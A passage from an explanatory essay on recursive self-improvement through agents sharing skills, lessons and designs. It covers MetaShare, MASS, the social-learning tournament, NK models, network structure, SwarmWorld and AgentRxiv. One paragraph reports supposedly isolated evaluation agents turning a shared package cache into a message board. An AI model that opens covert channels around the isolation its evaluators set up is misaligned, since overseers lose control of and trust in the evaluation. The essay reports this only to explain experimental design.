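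Bhutani and colleagues reduced the shared material much further. In their system, MetaShare, each tested change becomes a short lesson that records what the agent tried and whether the score went up or down. Later agents read the best and worst lessons from other parents. This makes it possible to switch off sharing while leaving the rest of the system in place. In the task of predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, the median score over five runs was 0.72 without the shared lessons and 0.78 with them, when both versions generated three candidate changes per generation. This is a smaller gain than GEA's, but it comes from a cleaner test. (The papers that gave these scores also helped to select the best agent, so both may be somewhat high.)

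The lessons have to be accurate. When Bhutani and colleagues replaced the records of failures with shuffled ones of the same length, the median score on Polyglot fell from 0.45 to 0.38, so the benefit does not come from the longer prompt alone.

### Comparing two attempts at one task

The Mendel Gödel Machine shares less at a time than GEA, but it selects what to share to explain a particular failure. When agents from two lineages have attempted the same task and at least one has failed, an agent that failed can read both attempts, work out what the other agent did differently, and adapt the idea to its own code. Liu and colleagues also let an agent compare its own attempts at two different tasks to look for a recurring weakness. The system tests agents more often on tasks that some agent has already failed, to make useful comparisons more common.

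Comparing a failed agent with a successful one might make the fault easier to find. Suppose a task depends on eight features of the scaffold and an agent fails because one of them is broken. From the failure alone, an editor can only guess, with a one-in-eight chance of picking the broken feature. Now suppose another agent has solved the task and has six of those features in identical form. Those six evidently work, at least in the other agent, so the fault is probably in one of the remaining two, and the chance of guessing correctly rises to one in two.

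Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model in which every feature is either right or wrong. In their simulations, they set the size of the advantage by hand. The simulations therefore show how much faster the search would go if comparisons helped, but don't test whether comparisons help with real code.

The experiments match costs better than GEA's did. The Mendel machine and HGM, which has no comparisons, had equal budgets, and the average token costs of their operations were similar. Liu and colleagues then removed each type of comparison in turn on the Polyglot subset:

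| Evidence available for an edit | Score |
|---|---|
| Single failures only (HGM) | 77.9% |
| Single failures and comparisons across tasks | 74.6% |
| Single failures and comparisons across lineages | 79.7% |
| All three (Mendel machine) | 93.2% |

The evidence for sharing is mixed. Removing comparisons across lineages lowered the score by 18.6 points, but adding them to single failures gained only 1.8 points over HGM, or about one task. Almost all of the improvement appears only when both types of comparison are present. They may work well together, or the full system may have had a lucky run. More independent runs are needed to tell these explanations apart, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few.

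### Training the base model on teamwork

None of the systems so far change the base model's weights, so agents have to rediscover or reread what earlier agents learned. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, MASS, that puts some of that experience into the weights. MASS uses copies of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, and repeats two stages.

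1. **Search for a way of working together.** For each training task, the model writes a plan for a team. One copy coordinates, and the plan sets out the other copies' roles, the order in which they work and what each must hand back. The team attempts the task, another copy compares the result with the best so far, and the model revises the plan.
2. **Train on the team's work.** The team follows the best plan 18 times on each task. Copies of the model judge the results in pairs, and the 15 best runs become training data. The researchers remove the plan from the coordinator's prompt, so that the model learns to organise a team without instructions.

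The trained model then takes over every role for the next cycle. This resembles Hinton's description of copies that pool what they learn, except that these copies share transcripts of their work instead of averaging changes to their weights. In the first cycle, Lee and colleagues trained on 119 runs from eight research-programming tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics.

Stronger outside models compared the trained model's work with the original model's on three similar tasks not used in training. They preferred the trained model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. On four public research benchmarks, the model's score per output token after two cycles was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original's. This measure can rise simply because the model writes less. On DSBench, a test of data science, the score itself rose only 2%, from 0.473 to 0.482, which is less than the variation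 between runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%.

The evidence that the model became better at improving itself is more interesting. Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out team plans written by itself and by the once-trained model, and the once-trained model's plans won 64% of the comparisons. The training data contained only work on tasks, not examples of writing plans. The model's agreement with the outside judges also rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. So MASS shows recursive improvement in the sense used here. The second cycle brought a larger gain than the first on the three test tasks, but two cycles are too few to show a trend.

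Lee and colleagues also tested whether teams produce better training data than agents working alone. A model trained on team runs beat the original model in 68.3% of comparisons, compared with 64.0% for one trained on solo runs, even though the solo version processed about 1.4 times as many training tokens. But the teams had the advantage of covering eight tasks, while the solo runs covered four, and a team run generated about 2.4 times as many tokens as a solo run. Team runs also relied on the search for good plans, and the training token count doesn't include the computation used for that search.

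## Agents that choose whether to copy their peers

In GEA and MASS, the researchers decided what agents would share and when. Agents that work on separate tasks for separate owners would have to decide for themselves, at each step, whether to search for an improvement or copy one. Copying usually takes an agent fewer resources than searching, but if every agent copies, none of them will find new improvements to copy.

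### Rogers's problem

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied this trade-off with an imaginary animal, the snerdwump. A snerdwump can behave in one of two ways, and the environment determines which is right. The right behaviour adds b to its fitness and the wrong one subtracts b. Some snerdwumps find the right behaviour by investigating for themselves, which reduces the benefit by a fraction c, so they gain b(1 − c). The others copy a random member of the previous generation, and in the simplest case copying itself does not reduce fitness.

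Copied information can be out of date. In each generation there is a probability u that something disturbs the environment, after which either behaviour is equally likely to be right and old information is worth nothing on average. If a fraction p of the population copies, a behaviour may pass through several copiers after somebody last checked it. Averaging over all the possible ages of the information, a copier gains

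b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

Suppose that c is 0.5 and u is 0.1. A snerdwump that investigates gains 0.5b whatever the others do. The first copier gains 0.9b, because everyone it could copy has just checked the environment. A copier's gain falls to 0.82b when half the population copies and to 0.5b when eight in nine do. If any more copied, copying would be worse than investigating, so natural selection keeps the share of copiers at eight in nine. Every snerdwump then gains 0.5b, the same as if nobody could copy.

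This result depends on the environment changing. If u is zero, a copier gets the full benefit as long as somebody is still investigating. Software designs can stay useful for a long time, so stale information may matter less for agents than for snerdwumps. But snerdwumps have only one right answer to find, while an agent can usually improve its design further. If all agents copy the best existing design and stop searching, it never gets better. Later theorists found that a population can escape Rogers's problem if its members copy first and search for themselves only when the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

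### The social-learning tournament

Rogers compared two fixed strategies. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010), in *Why Copy Others?*, offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy anyone could devise, and received 104 entries. Their simulated agents could perform 100 behaviours, each with its own payoff, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round an agent made one of three moves:

- **Innovate:** learn the payoff of a random behaviour that it did not already know.
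- **Observe:** see a behaviour that another agent was performing, with some error.
- **Exploit:** perform a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Agents died at random, and those with higher average payoffs were more likely to have offspring, which usually inherited their parent's strategy. The strategies first competed in pairs, and then the ten best competed all together.

The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and innovation would do best. When Rendell and colleagues rewrote it to learn only by innovating, it came last among the finalists. They had not expected copying to do so well, because innovating took no longer and always returned accurate information. In the first stage, agents learned nothing new from 53% of their Observe moves, mostly because they already knew the behaviour.

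Copying worked because agents usually perform the best behaviour they know, so a copier sees behaviours that others have already selected for their payoffs. The tournament drew payoffs from an exponential distribution, in which most are small and a few are large. If a random behaviour is worth 1 on average, the best of five is worth an average of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.28. In simulations without this selection, copiers did badly.

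The winner also allowed for the age of its information. If it had recorded a payoff w for a behaviour i rounds ago, it estimated the behaviour's present value as

w(1 − q)^i + m(1 − (1 − q)^i),

where q is the estimated chance that a payoff changes in one round and m is the average payoff. With q at 0.05 and m at 2, a payoff of 10 recorded 20 rounds ago counts as 4.9. A behaviour that paid 6 in the last round would look better.

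Copying helped strategies win, but it could lower the average payoff of everyone in the population, including the copiers. When Rendell and colleagues ran each finalist in a population of its own, the strategies that had ranked highest tended to earn the least. In a mixed population, they had copied new behaviours from agents that innovated. On their own, the strategies that only copied got new behaviours from copying errors, and when the researchers removed the errors, those populations could not keep their payoffs high.

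### Measuring improvement at matched cost

In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) tested how language models choose whether to copy their peers. Each agent works on its own tasks, earns reward only from them, and keeps a library of skills. In each round, it can revise one of its skills, observe a peer, or skip learning. Observing adds the peer's most recently used skill to the library and reveals the reward the peer received. The agent then picks any skill in its library to use on a task. All of this draws on one allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, so an agent that deliberates too long about whom to copy may run out before finishing its task.

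Jha and colleagues define recursive social improvement by two conditions. There must be recursive transmission, in which one agent revises a skill, another copies it, and an agent then revises the copy. The population must also have a positive social advantage,

ΔJ(C) = J(social; C) − J(solo; C).

After a population has used C tokens in total, J is the average expected reward of its agents' current skills. The solo population has the same number of agents, but they cannot observe one another.

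C includes the tokens used by every agent, so it counts the search behind a copied skill once, when an agent discovers the skill. Suppose one agent uses 900 tokens to find a skill and another uses 100 to copy it. Counting only the copier's tokens would leave out most of the tokens behind the skill. The formula counts all 1,000 and compares the pair with two solo agents that have also used 1,000 between them. Both groups can search in parallel, so the social group gains no advantage merely from having more searchers. To do better, its agents must gain more from their exchanges than they would have from using the same tokens on their own searches.

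Reward per token is a simpler measure, but it favours whoever stops early. Jha and colleagues give the example of a student who works alone and scores 80% after five hours of study and 82% after ten, while another learns from a friend and stops after five hours with 80%. The second student looks almost twice as good per hour of study (16 points against 8.2), even though both had the same score after five hours. Jha and colleagues call a population efficient if it gets more reward per token, and effective if it beats independent learners that use the same number of tokens.

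### Ten agents and 25 options

The first experiment was a simplified version of the tournament in which agents could share discoveries but not improve them. Ten agents chose among 25 options for 100 rounds, and each option's payoff varied randomly around a fixed average. Before choosing, an agent could look at one peer's previous choice and payoff. Each agent had 4,096 tokens per round, could not save unused ones, and earned nothing if it failed to choose.

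Jha and colleagues first checked that copying could help in this setting, using a standard rule called the upper confidence bound (UCB). The rule adds a bonus to each option's estimated payoff and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is roughly √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of choices so far and n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. After 100 choices, an option tried four times gets a bonus of 1.5 and one tried 40 times gets 0.5, so the rule keeps returning to options the agent has rarely tried. In the social version, an agent used UCB twice, first to decide whether to consult a peer and which one, and then to choose an option.

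The social version earned 25.68 ± 2.87 more reward per agent over the 100 rounds than the solo version (figures after ± are standard errors). It gained mainly by finding good options sooner. The three language models did not benefit in the same way:

| Model | Social advantage at matched cost, in reward per round | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6 ± 13.4% |
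| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8 ± 11.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9 ± 7.8% |

Only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen and Ministral earned about the same reward with or without peers but used more tokens with them.

The agents generally copied good options. When GPT-OSS chose a copied option and had also discovered options itself, the copied one was better than its best discovery 93.2% of the time. But once the agents could see their peers' good options, they converged on those and stopped trying the rest. Qwen also had a separate problem. Its social agents deliberated so long that they made a choice in only 81.0% of rounds, compared with 98.1% for its solo agents.

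Language models may also copy for poor reasons. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) compared language-model agents with people and search algorithms as they searched a grid for high payoffs. The default language-model agents copied a neighbour's position 77% of the time, against 54% for people, and payoff influenced their copying less than any other group's. Two Bayesian search algorithms copied almost as often (74% and 75%) and clustered just as tightly but scored higher, so frequent copying alone does not explain the language models' poor results. The measure of copying is imperfect because it includes cases where a player independently reaches a spot where a neighbour has just been.

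### Two attempted fixes

Jha and colleagues tried to correct each problem directly, applying the same fixes to solo and social populations. To prevent wasted rounds, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for making the choice. To keep agents exploring, they blocked observation in a random 15% of cases and made the agent choose an option it had neither tried nor seen, if any remained.

Both fixes worked as intended, but neither made social populations reliably better than solo ones. Reserving tokens raised the share of rounds in which Qwen's social agents made a choice by 19.5 percentage points, and forced exploration made GPT-OSS's social agents use a wider range of options. Forced exploration also raised Ministral's reward per round by 1.03 in solo populations but by only 0.33 in social ones, perhaps partly because the social agents then left more of their choices unfinished.

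Agents sometimes earned more even when they explored less. In another version of the experiment, with an effectively unlimited number of options, all three models discovered fewer options for themselves when they could watch peers. GPT-OSS nevertheless earned 0.82 ± 0.47 more per round with peers than alone. Having good options readily available can outweigh the loss of exploration, at least over 100 rounds.

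A third version used eight written procedures for scheduling jobs. Social agents did better than solo agents at first, but the solo agents could use only the procedure they started with. When Jha and colleagues let both groups acquire all eight, most of the social agents' advantage disappeared. An experiment can easily overstate the value of sharing if the solo group can't get the same designs.

### Copying and revising skill files

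In the main experiment, agents could improve what they copied. Populations of five agents wrote skill files for IFBench, a benchmark whose answers must each satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Jha and colleagues used two larger models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, and ran six populations of each model in each condition. The agents learned for 49 rounds on the same 100 training examples, and the researchers tested their skills on 200 others.

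In each round, an agent could revise a skill, retest one or leave its library unchanged. Agents in the social populations could also observe a peer. An open-source program called OpenEvolve wrote the revisions and scored them on the training examples. An agent that copied a file also received the peer's training score, and it could use the file unchanged or revise it.

| Social populations compared with solo | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
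|---|---|---|
| Social advantage at matched cost, in percentage points | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Average accuracy during learning, in points | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Final accuracy, in points | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Learning tokens, in millions | −17.34 ± 2.08 | −1.74 ± 3.32 |
| Share of rounds spent observing peers | 35.9% | 8.4% |

Neither model's advantage at matched cost is statistically significant, so neither met the definition of recursive social improvement. However, with only six populations of each model, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. These figures imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.8 to +1.0 points for GPT-OSS and −1.2 to +3.2 for GLM. Skill evolution raised each model's accuracy by about six points in earlier single-agent tests, so an extra three for GLM would be a large gain.

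Access to peers changed how the models learned. GPT-OSS used a third fewer learning tokens because its agents often copied a file instead of writing a revision, but this did not improve its results. Part of the saving comes from the design of the experiment, which requires a test on 100 examples for every new revision but not for a copied file. GLM copied much less, and mostly early on. Its agents with access to peers seemed to improve sooner than its solo agents, which had roughly caught up by the end.

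### Fewer independent lineages

Jha and colleagues traced the history of every skill in use at the end of each run. They defined a lineage as one agent's first revision of the shared starting file and everything descended from it. Solo populations of five agents finished with an average of 4.83 lineages for GPT-OSS and 5 for GLM, while social populations finished with 1 for GPT-OSS and 2.33 for GLM. All five agents in a social GPT-OSS population typically ended up with descendants of a single early revision.

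Agents built on one another's work. At the end, 83% of the skills in GPT-OSS's social populations and 57% of those in GLM's came from a revision that was copied from another agent and then revised further. But social populations didn't produce longer chains of revisions than solo agents did. The final skills had gone through an average of 3.5 revisions in GPT-OSS's social populations and 3.7 in its solo ones, compared with 5.6 and 5.7 for GLM.

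This may explain why sharing added so little. The ten machines in the earlier example gained a lot because each could combine its own discoveries with everyone else's. Here, an agent that copied a peer's file added it to the library as an alternative to its own, and each revision started from one file. The agents also learned from the same examples with the same base model, so their discoveries may have overlapped heavily. The number of lineages is the number of starting points that survived. It doesn't measure how varied the final skills were, because descendants of one revision can differ a good deal.

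### When to copy, and from whom

GLM had copied early and improved sooner, so Jha and colleagues tested whether early copying was the reason. They made every agent observe exactly four times, either at random points in the first ten rounds or once in each quarter of the run. Spreading out the observations raised GLM's final accuracy by 2.42 ± 0.46 points over early observation and by 3.00 ± 1.13 points over solo learning. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference in the same direction, but it was not significant.

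Late copying probably worked better because peers had more time to produce something useful. When GLM's agents observed peers early, 79% of the files they copied differed from the starting file, compared with 96% when observations were spread out. The three-point lead in final accuracy over solo learning is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't hold resources equal.

Choosing whom to copy is also difficult for language models. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. In most runs the agents settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. A UCB rule mostly chose the better peer but occasionally tried the other. Both models in the skill-file experiment gave the most attention to the peers listed first, although those peers' scores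 were no better than the others'.

Jha and colleagues then had a simple rule, instead of the language models, decide in each round whether an agent would revise one of its own skills or copy a particular peer. One version of the rule used UCB, and the other chose at random. Both versions used 76–78% fewer learning tokens than OpenEvolve working alone, and their final accuracy was within about one point of OpenEvolve's.

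Most of this saving arises because an agent that picks at random among itself and four peers revises in only about one round in five, so it avoids roughly 80% of the expensive tests. The near-equal accuracy suggests that OpenEvolve's later revisions added little. However, copying did seem to help GLM at matched cost, where random choice scored 1.56 ± 0.36 points above OpenEvolve. This is the strongest sign of a social advantage in the skill-file experiment, though Jha and colleagues did not correct it for the number of comparisons. The comparison also uses OpenEvolve's score from less than a quarter of the way through its spending, so it is evidence of faster early progress and not of a higher final level.

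UCB had no clear advantage over random choice. By the time it had to choose between peers, copying had spread the same few high-scoring files through the population, and the peers' training scores typically differed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. Jha and colleagues suggest that a good chooser would have to predict which peer is likely to make the next discovery, because current scores provide so little information.

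The researchers list several limits on their findings. They tested few models and only one benchmark with evolving skills. All the agents in a population used the same model and worked on the same kind of task. Peers were always listed in the same order, so the researchers cannot tell a preference for certain peers from a preference for the top of the list. Agents saw only their latest observation in full and could not revise the prompts that guided their decisions. The researchers matched costs after the runs, using what the populations had spent, instead of giving both sides a fixed budget in advance.

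### Why Group-Evolving Agents gained more

These weak results are compatible with GEA's leads of 14 and 20 points over isolated lineages. In GEA, both parents still revise their own code every time they share, whereas an agent in the skill-file experiment gave up its chance to revise in any round when it observed a peer. GEA's agents also do not have to decide whom to learn from, and they can add a tool from another lineage to their own code, which makes it easier for improvements to accumulate in one agent.

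The two experiments also measured different things. Weng and colleagues mainly compared the best agent each method produced, while Jha and colleagues averaged over all agents in a population. A population can produce one excellent agent without raising its average much, although GEA's top five agents were also better than the baseline's.

The other main difference is that Jha and colleagues matched token use, whereas Weng and colleagues matched only the number of agents. It is therefore unclear how much of GEA's lead would remain if token use were matched.

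## How the pattern of connections affects discovery

Every agent in the skill-file experiment could observe all four of its peers, and the GPT-OSS groups usually ended up with descendants of a single early revision. A group can instead limit who sees whose designs, or how often. Whether these limits help depends first on whether the parts of a design can improve independently.

### When parts depend on one another

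The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed the NK model in the 1980s to study evolution when genes interact, and social scientists later applied it to groups solving problems. In the model, a design has N parts, each with two possible versions. Each part's contribution depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. The design's value is the average of these contributions.

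For example, a scaffold might have three parts: a file editor, the prompt that explains the editor to the base model, and a limit on attempts at each task. The editor and the prompt depend on each other, because a model will use the editor incorrectly if the prompt describes a different one. The attempt limit depends on the editor. So N, the number of parts, is 3, and K, the number of other parts each one depends on, is 1. The contributions in this table are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10.

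| Editor | Prompt | Attempts | Contributions | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | One | 5, 5, 2 | 4 |
| Old | Old | Three | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| New | Old | One | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| New | Old | Three | 1, 2, 6 | 3 |
| Old | New | One | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Old | New | Three | 2, 2, 5 | 3 |
| New | New | One | 9, 9, 3 | 7 |
| New | New | Three | 9, 9, 6 | 8 |

If an agent starts with the old editor, the old prompt and one attempt, and keeps only changes that help, it will move to three attempts, reach a value of 5 and get stuck there. This design is a local peak, meaning that no single change can improve it. Changing the editor or the prompt alone lowers the value to 3, and reaching the design with a value of 8 requires changing both at once.

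If K is 0, there is only one peak, because each part has a best version regardless of the other parts. If K is N − 1, its maximum, changing any part alters every contribution, so similar designs have unrelated values. A design is a peak if it has a higher value than the N designs that differ from it in one part. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to have the highest value, so a design has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak, and there are 2ᴺ/(N + 1) peaks on average. With 20 parts, that is about 50,000 peaks among roughly a million designs.

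On problems with several peaks, the timing of an exchange can determine which peak a group reaches. Suppose agent X starts with all the old parts and one attempt, which scores 4, while agent Y has the new editor, the old prompt and one attempt, which scores 2. If they work apart for one round and each makes its best single change, X reaches 5 and Y reaches 7 by changing its prompt. X can then copy Y, and both reach 8 a round later. But if they compare designs at the start, Y copies X and gives up the new editor, and both get stuck at 5. DGM's archive guards against this kind of loss by keeping low-scoring designs available.

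### Fast and slow networks

In *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, Lazer and Friedman (2007) simulated 100 agents working on NK problems. In each round, an agent copied its neighbours' best design if that was better than its own. Otherwise, it tried changing one part of its own design and kept the change if it helped. In a fully connected group, a new best design can reach everyone in one round, while in a line of 100 agents it takes 99 rounds to travel from one end to the other.

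On complex problems, the networks that spread designs fastest did better in the short run and worse in the long run. Slower networks kept more designs in use, so the agents searched from more starting points. Moderately connected groups did best over intermediate periods.

Mason and Watts (2012) found, by contrast, that groups of people did better in faster networks, even though the task had features that were supposed to favour slow ones. *Collaborative Learning in Networks* describes 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 searched a map for oil. Each person could see where three others had drilled and how much they had earned. The researchers changed who was connected to whom, so information could cross some networks in fewer steps than others.

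These results may conflict less than they seem. Each game lasted only 15 rounds, and fast networks also did better in the short run in Lazer and Friedman's simulations. With 16 people, even the slowest network spread information much faster than a line of 100 agents does. People also explored more or less depending on the network, whereas the simulated agents followed the same rule everywhere. Everybody had three neighbours, so Mason and Watts tested the arrangement of connections, not their number.

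Whether a fast or slow network does better also depends on how members choose what to copy. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) simulated two copying rules in *Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance*. Slow networks did better when members copied the best performer among their contacts, as Lazer and Friedman had found, but fast networks did better when members copied the most common design among their contacts.

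Suppose that 10% of a large group has a good new design and each of the others looks at three members at random. The chance that at least one of the three has the new design is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and an agent that copies the best performer will then adopt it. An agent that copies the majority adopts the design only if at least two of the three have it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%. This suggests that a group that copies the majority can use a faster network, because the copying rule already slows the spread of new designs. Barkoczi and Galesic found that copying the majority of a small sample worked best on complex problems, while copying the best performer worked best on simple ones.

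AI systems that share designs usually favour high scores, as GEA does when it chooses parents, so the finding about copying the best performer is more relevant to them. But language models don't follow either rule consistently. In the grid-search experiment, payoffs influenced them less than they influenced people.

*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, concludes that networks of language-model agents perform best when they are moderately sparse. Agents in very sparse networks cannot pool what they know, while in very dense networks every error reaches everyone. The review also reports that when agents chose their own connections, those with similar values formed tight, closed clusters, which made them worse at complex problems, while those with diverse values formed more connections between clusters.

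### Combining discoveries from separate groups

Many technologies combine earlier inventions, but the network simulations model a group's search for one good design. In *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) gave groups of six people a task in which simple innovations could be combined into more complex ones. Development could follow two separate paths, and the most advanced innovations needed products from both. Some groups were fully connected, while others were split into subgroups with limited contact.

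The fully connected groups tended to converge on one path, so they had nothing from the other path to combine with it. Partially connected groups produced more varied solutions, and some reached complex innovations that no fully connected group did. Complete isolation would not have worked either, because no group could have combined the products of the two paths. Similarly, useful tools stayed on separate branches when lineages were isolated in the GEA experiment. Derex and Boyd designed the task so that the two paths had to be combined, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't establish how many real problems have this structure.

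### SwarmWorld

SwarmWorld, which Pal, Wang and Buehler built at MIT in 2026, is a much larger test with language-model agents. The Vietnamese news site Soha describes a map of 72 by 54 squares with 200 agents, who start out equal and have no assigned jobs. The agents gather materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed, run experiments, and build devices to make the environment more resilient to drought, pollution and storms. They also write controllers, the programs that run the devices. A fixed simulator determines whether a device works, according to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry on the project.

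The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Can agents talk, teach and trade? | Can they copy one another's controllers? | Do they share a world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | No | Yes | Yes |
| No explicit inheritance | No | No | Yes |
| Independent worlds | No | No | No |

Without explicit inheritance, agents could still notice that a resource had run low or that a new machine had appeared, but they could not see who had made the machine or build on its code. For the independent condition, the researchers put each of 100 agents in a separate world with the same opportunities to make decisions, then took the best result on each measure.

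In one case that Soha reports, an agent built a chitin device whose controller had a humidity threshold of 0.35. Another agent came across the device, copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the new version in its own device to compare how the two performed on site. The original kept running, so the group now had both versions. Neither agent had to send a message, but this could have happened only in the two conditions that allowed agents to copy controllers.

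The shared world therefore serves much the same purpose as DGM's archive. It "acted as an external memory and transmission medium", according to the MIT paper (quoted in Downes, 2026). Envisioning reports that most reuse began when an agent observed an existing device, not when agents communicated. By inspecting a working device's program and watching what it does in local conditions, an agent can also learn things that a message might leave out.

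The agents divided up the work without being told to. Some travelled widely to explore and experiment, while others stayed near the devices to build, program and maintain them. They switched between these roles over time.

### What the shared worlds achieved

At the end, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed the devices to a series of droughts, storms and pollution. The score measured how well the devices as a whole kept providing their services without repair. Soha reports an average score of 0.0446 for the shared world without explicit inheritance, about 25% higher than the 0.0356 for the independent worlds.

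This lead must have come from something about sharing a world other than copying controllers, which the higher-scoring condition did not allow. For example, an agent that sees a machine dealing with drought can build one that deals with pollution. The result is therefore weak evidence that sharing designs helps, but good evidence that agents can complement one another without talking.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly measure the shared world's advantage. Many agents contributed devices to the shared world, while each independent world had only one builder, so scoring the whole collection favours the shared world. However, the independent condition was represented by the best of its 100 worlds, which works in its favour. Equal opportunities to make decisions also don't guarantee equal computation, since an agent with more devices to inspect may use more tokens on each decision.

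Communication and explicit inheritance had less consistent effects. According to Envisioning, they increased collaboration, but their effect on how well the technology worked depended on what the researchers measured and over what period. Societies that shared designs developed a broader and more resilient set of devices, while independent search remained competitive at producing the single best device. The MIT paper, as Downes quotes it, calls this "a bounded form of swarm advantage".

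Independent search is good at finding a single exceptional design because it makes many separate attempts. With the exponential payoffs used in the social-learning tournament, the best of 100 independent attempts is worth, on average, 5.2 times the mean payoff. Agents that can see one another's designs make fewer separate attempts if they settle early on a few. But a collection of devices has to deal with drought, storms and pollution, and the best single device may handle only one of them.

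The mature SwarmWorld society was only partly connected. Downes quotes the paper's description of "persistent, modular technological neighborhoods", with a few local hubs and some agents or devices linking the communities. This resembles the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But SwarmWorld's structure emerged during the simulation instead of being imposed, so it is hard to say whether it improved the results.

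### Sharing through files and caches

Stigmergy, a term biologists first used for how termites build nests, is coordination through traces left in a shared environment. Language-model agents can do this without being told to. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had access to a shared writable store, with no instruction to collaborate and no indication that the store was shared. In two separate implementations, the agents succeeded jointly in 49 and 47 of 50 simulated worlds, compared with none when each agent had a private store with an identical interface.

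Lineages can be hard to keep apart because agents may communicate through shared infrastructure. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in OpenAI evaluations noticed one another's traces in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. A developer who wants lineages to search separately therefore has to separate their caches, scratch folders and memory as well as block their messages. Otherwise, a control group meant to be independent may also be sharing designs.

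Stored designs also need upkeep to remain useful. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store that gradually corrupted its contents and deleted them after about 16 cycles. The agents' only memory between cycles was the store and their messages. Some names and phrases still outlasted the deletion limit because agents kept reading and rewriting them.

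How the agents organised the store greatly affected how much corrupted text they read. In runs where they kept adding to a few large entries, 38–52% of the stored text they read was corrupted, compared with 5–18% in runs where they wrote new entries every cycle and read them in the next. The agents were writing stories and inventing worlds, not improving designs, so the experiment does not show that rewriting preserves a working program. A story can still be recognisable after it is paraphrased, but a small error in a controller may stop it from working.

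### How often to exchange designs

When improvements are independent, agents should share them as soon as they have tested them. There is only one peak, so early copying cannot trap the group, and any delay leaves some agents without a useful change. The ten machines in the opening example, whose gains multiplied, had independent improvements.

A group can check whether changes have independent effects by testing them separately and together. In the scaffold example, starting from the design worth 5, the new editor or the new prompt alone lowers the value by 2, but together they raise it by 3. If their effects were independent, the two changes together would lower it by 4. When the gap is this large, copying one part can make a design worse, so an agent should copy the parts that work together or adapt the new part to its own design.

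Periods of separate work between exchanges help with problems that have strong interactions. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested this in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence*, where groups of three people tried to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Some saw one another's solutions in every round, some in every third round and some never. Constant contact raised the average quality of solutions but made the group less likely to find the best one. Intermittent contact raised the average about as much, and groups with it found the best solution about as often as people working alone. Spacing out observations also helped GLM's agents in the skill-file experiment, though those agents did not work in separate groups.

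No single interval will suit every problem. A new approach needs enough time to overtake the established one before agents compare scores, which took one round in the scaffold example but could take dozens in a real search. If agents wait longer than that, those with weaker designs go without the better one in the meantime. If little time remains, it makes sense to share the best design immediately, since no agent will have time to develop a new approach.

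The best pattern of connections also depends on the aim of the search. Making many independent attempts and comparing the results may be enough to find one exceptional device. Separate groups need regular contact to develop technology that combines several lines of work, and agents building a collection of devices that must work together need to see what others have already built. A developer who doesn't know which kind of problem they have could run several groups with different exchange intervals, although each group would have less computation.

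## Agents that share findings, and what each extra agent adds

The SwarmWorld agents that copied a controller could run it immediately, whereas agents that share research findings have to turn them into working changes themselves. But a finding can help agents whose code looks nothing like that of the agent that shared it.

### A preprint server for agents

Schmidgall and Moor (2025) built AgentRxiv, a website where groups of agents publish papers for one another. Each group, called a laboratory, is a set of language-model agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. A laboratory reads earlier work, plans and runs an experiment, and writes a paper, which other laboratories can read as soon as it is on the site. When a laboratory searches the site, AgentRxiv turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its content, as it does with every stored paper, and returns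 the papers whose numbers are closest to the query's.

The laboratories ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. Their task was to find better ways to prompt a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, so that it would score higher on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Before writing each paper, a laboratory read five papers from AgentRxiv and five from an ordinary preprint server.

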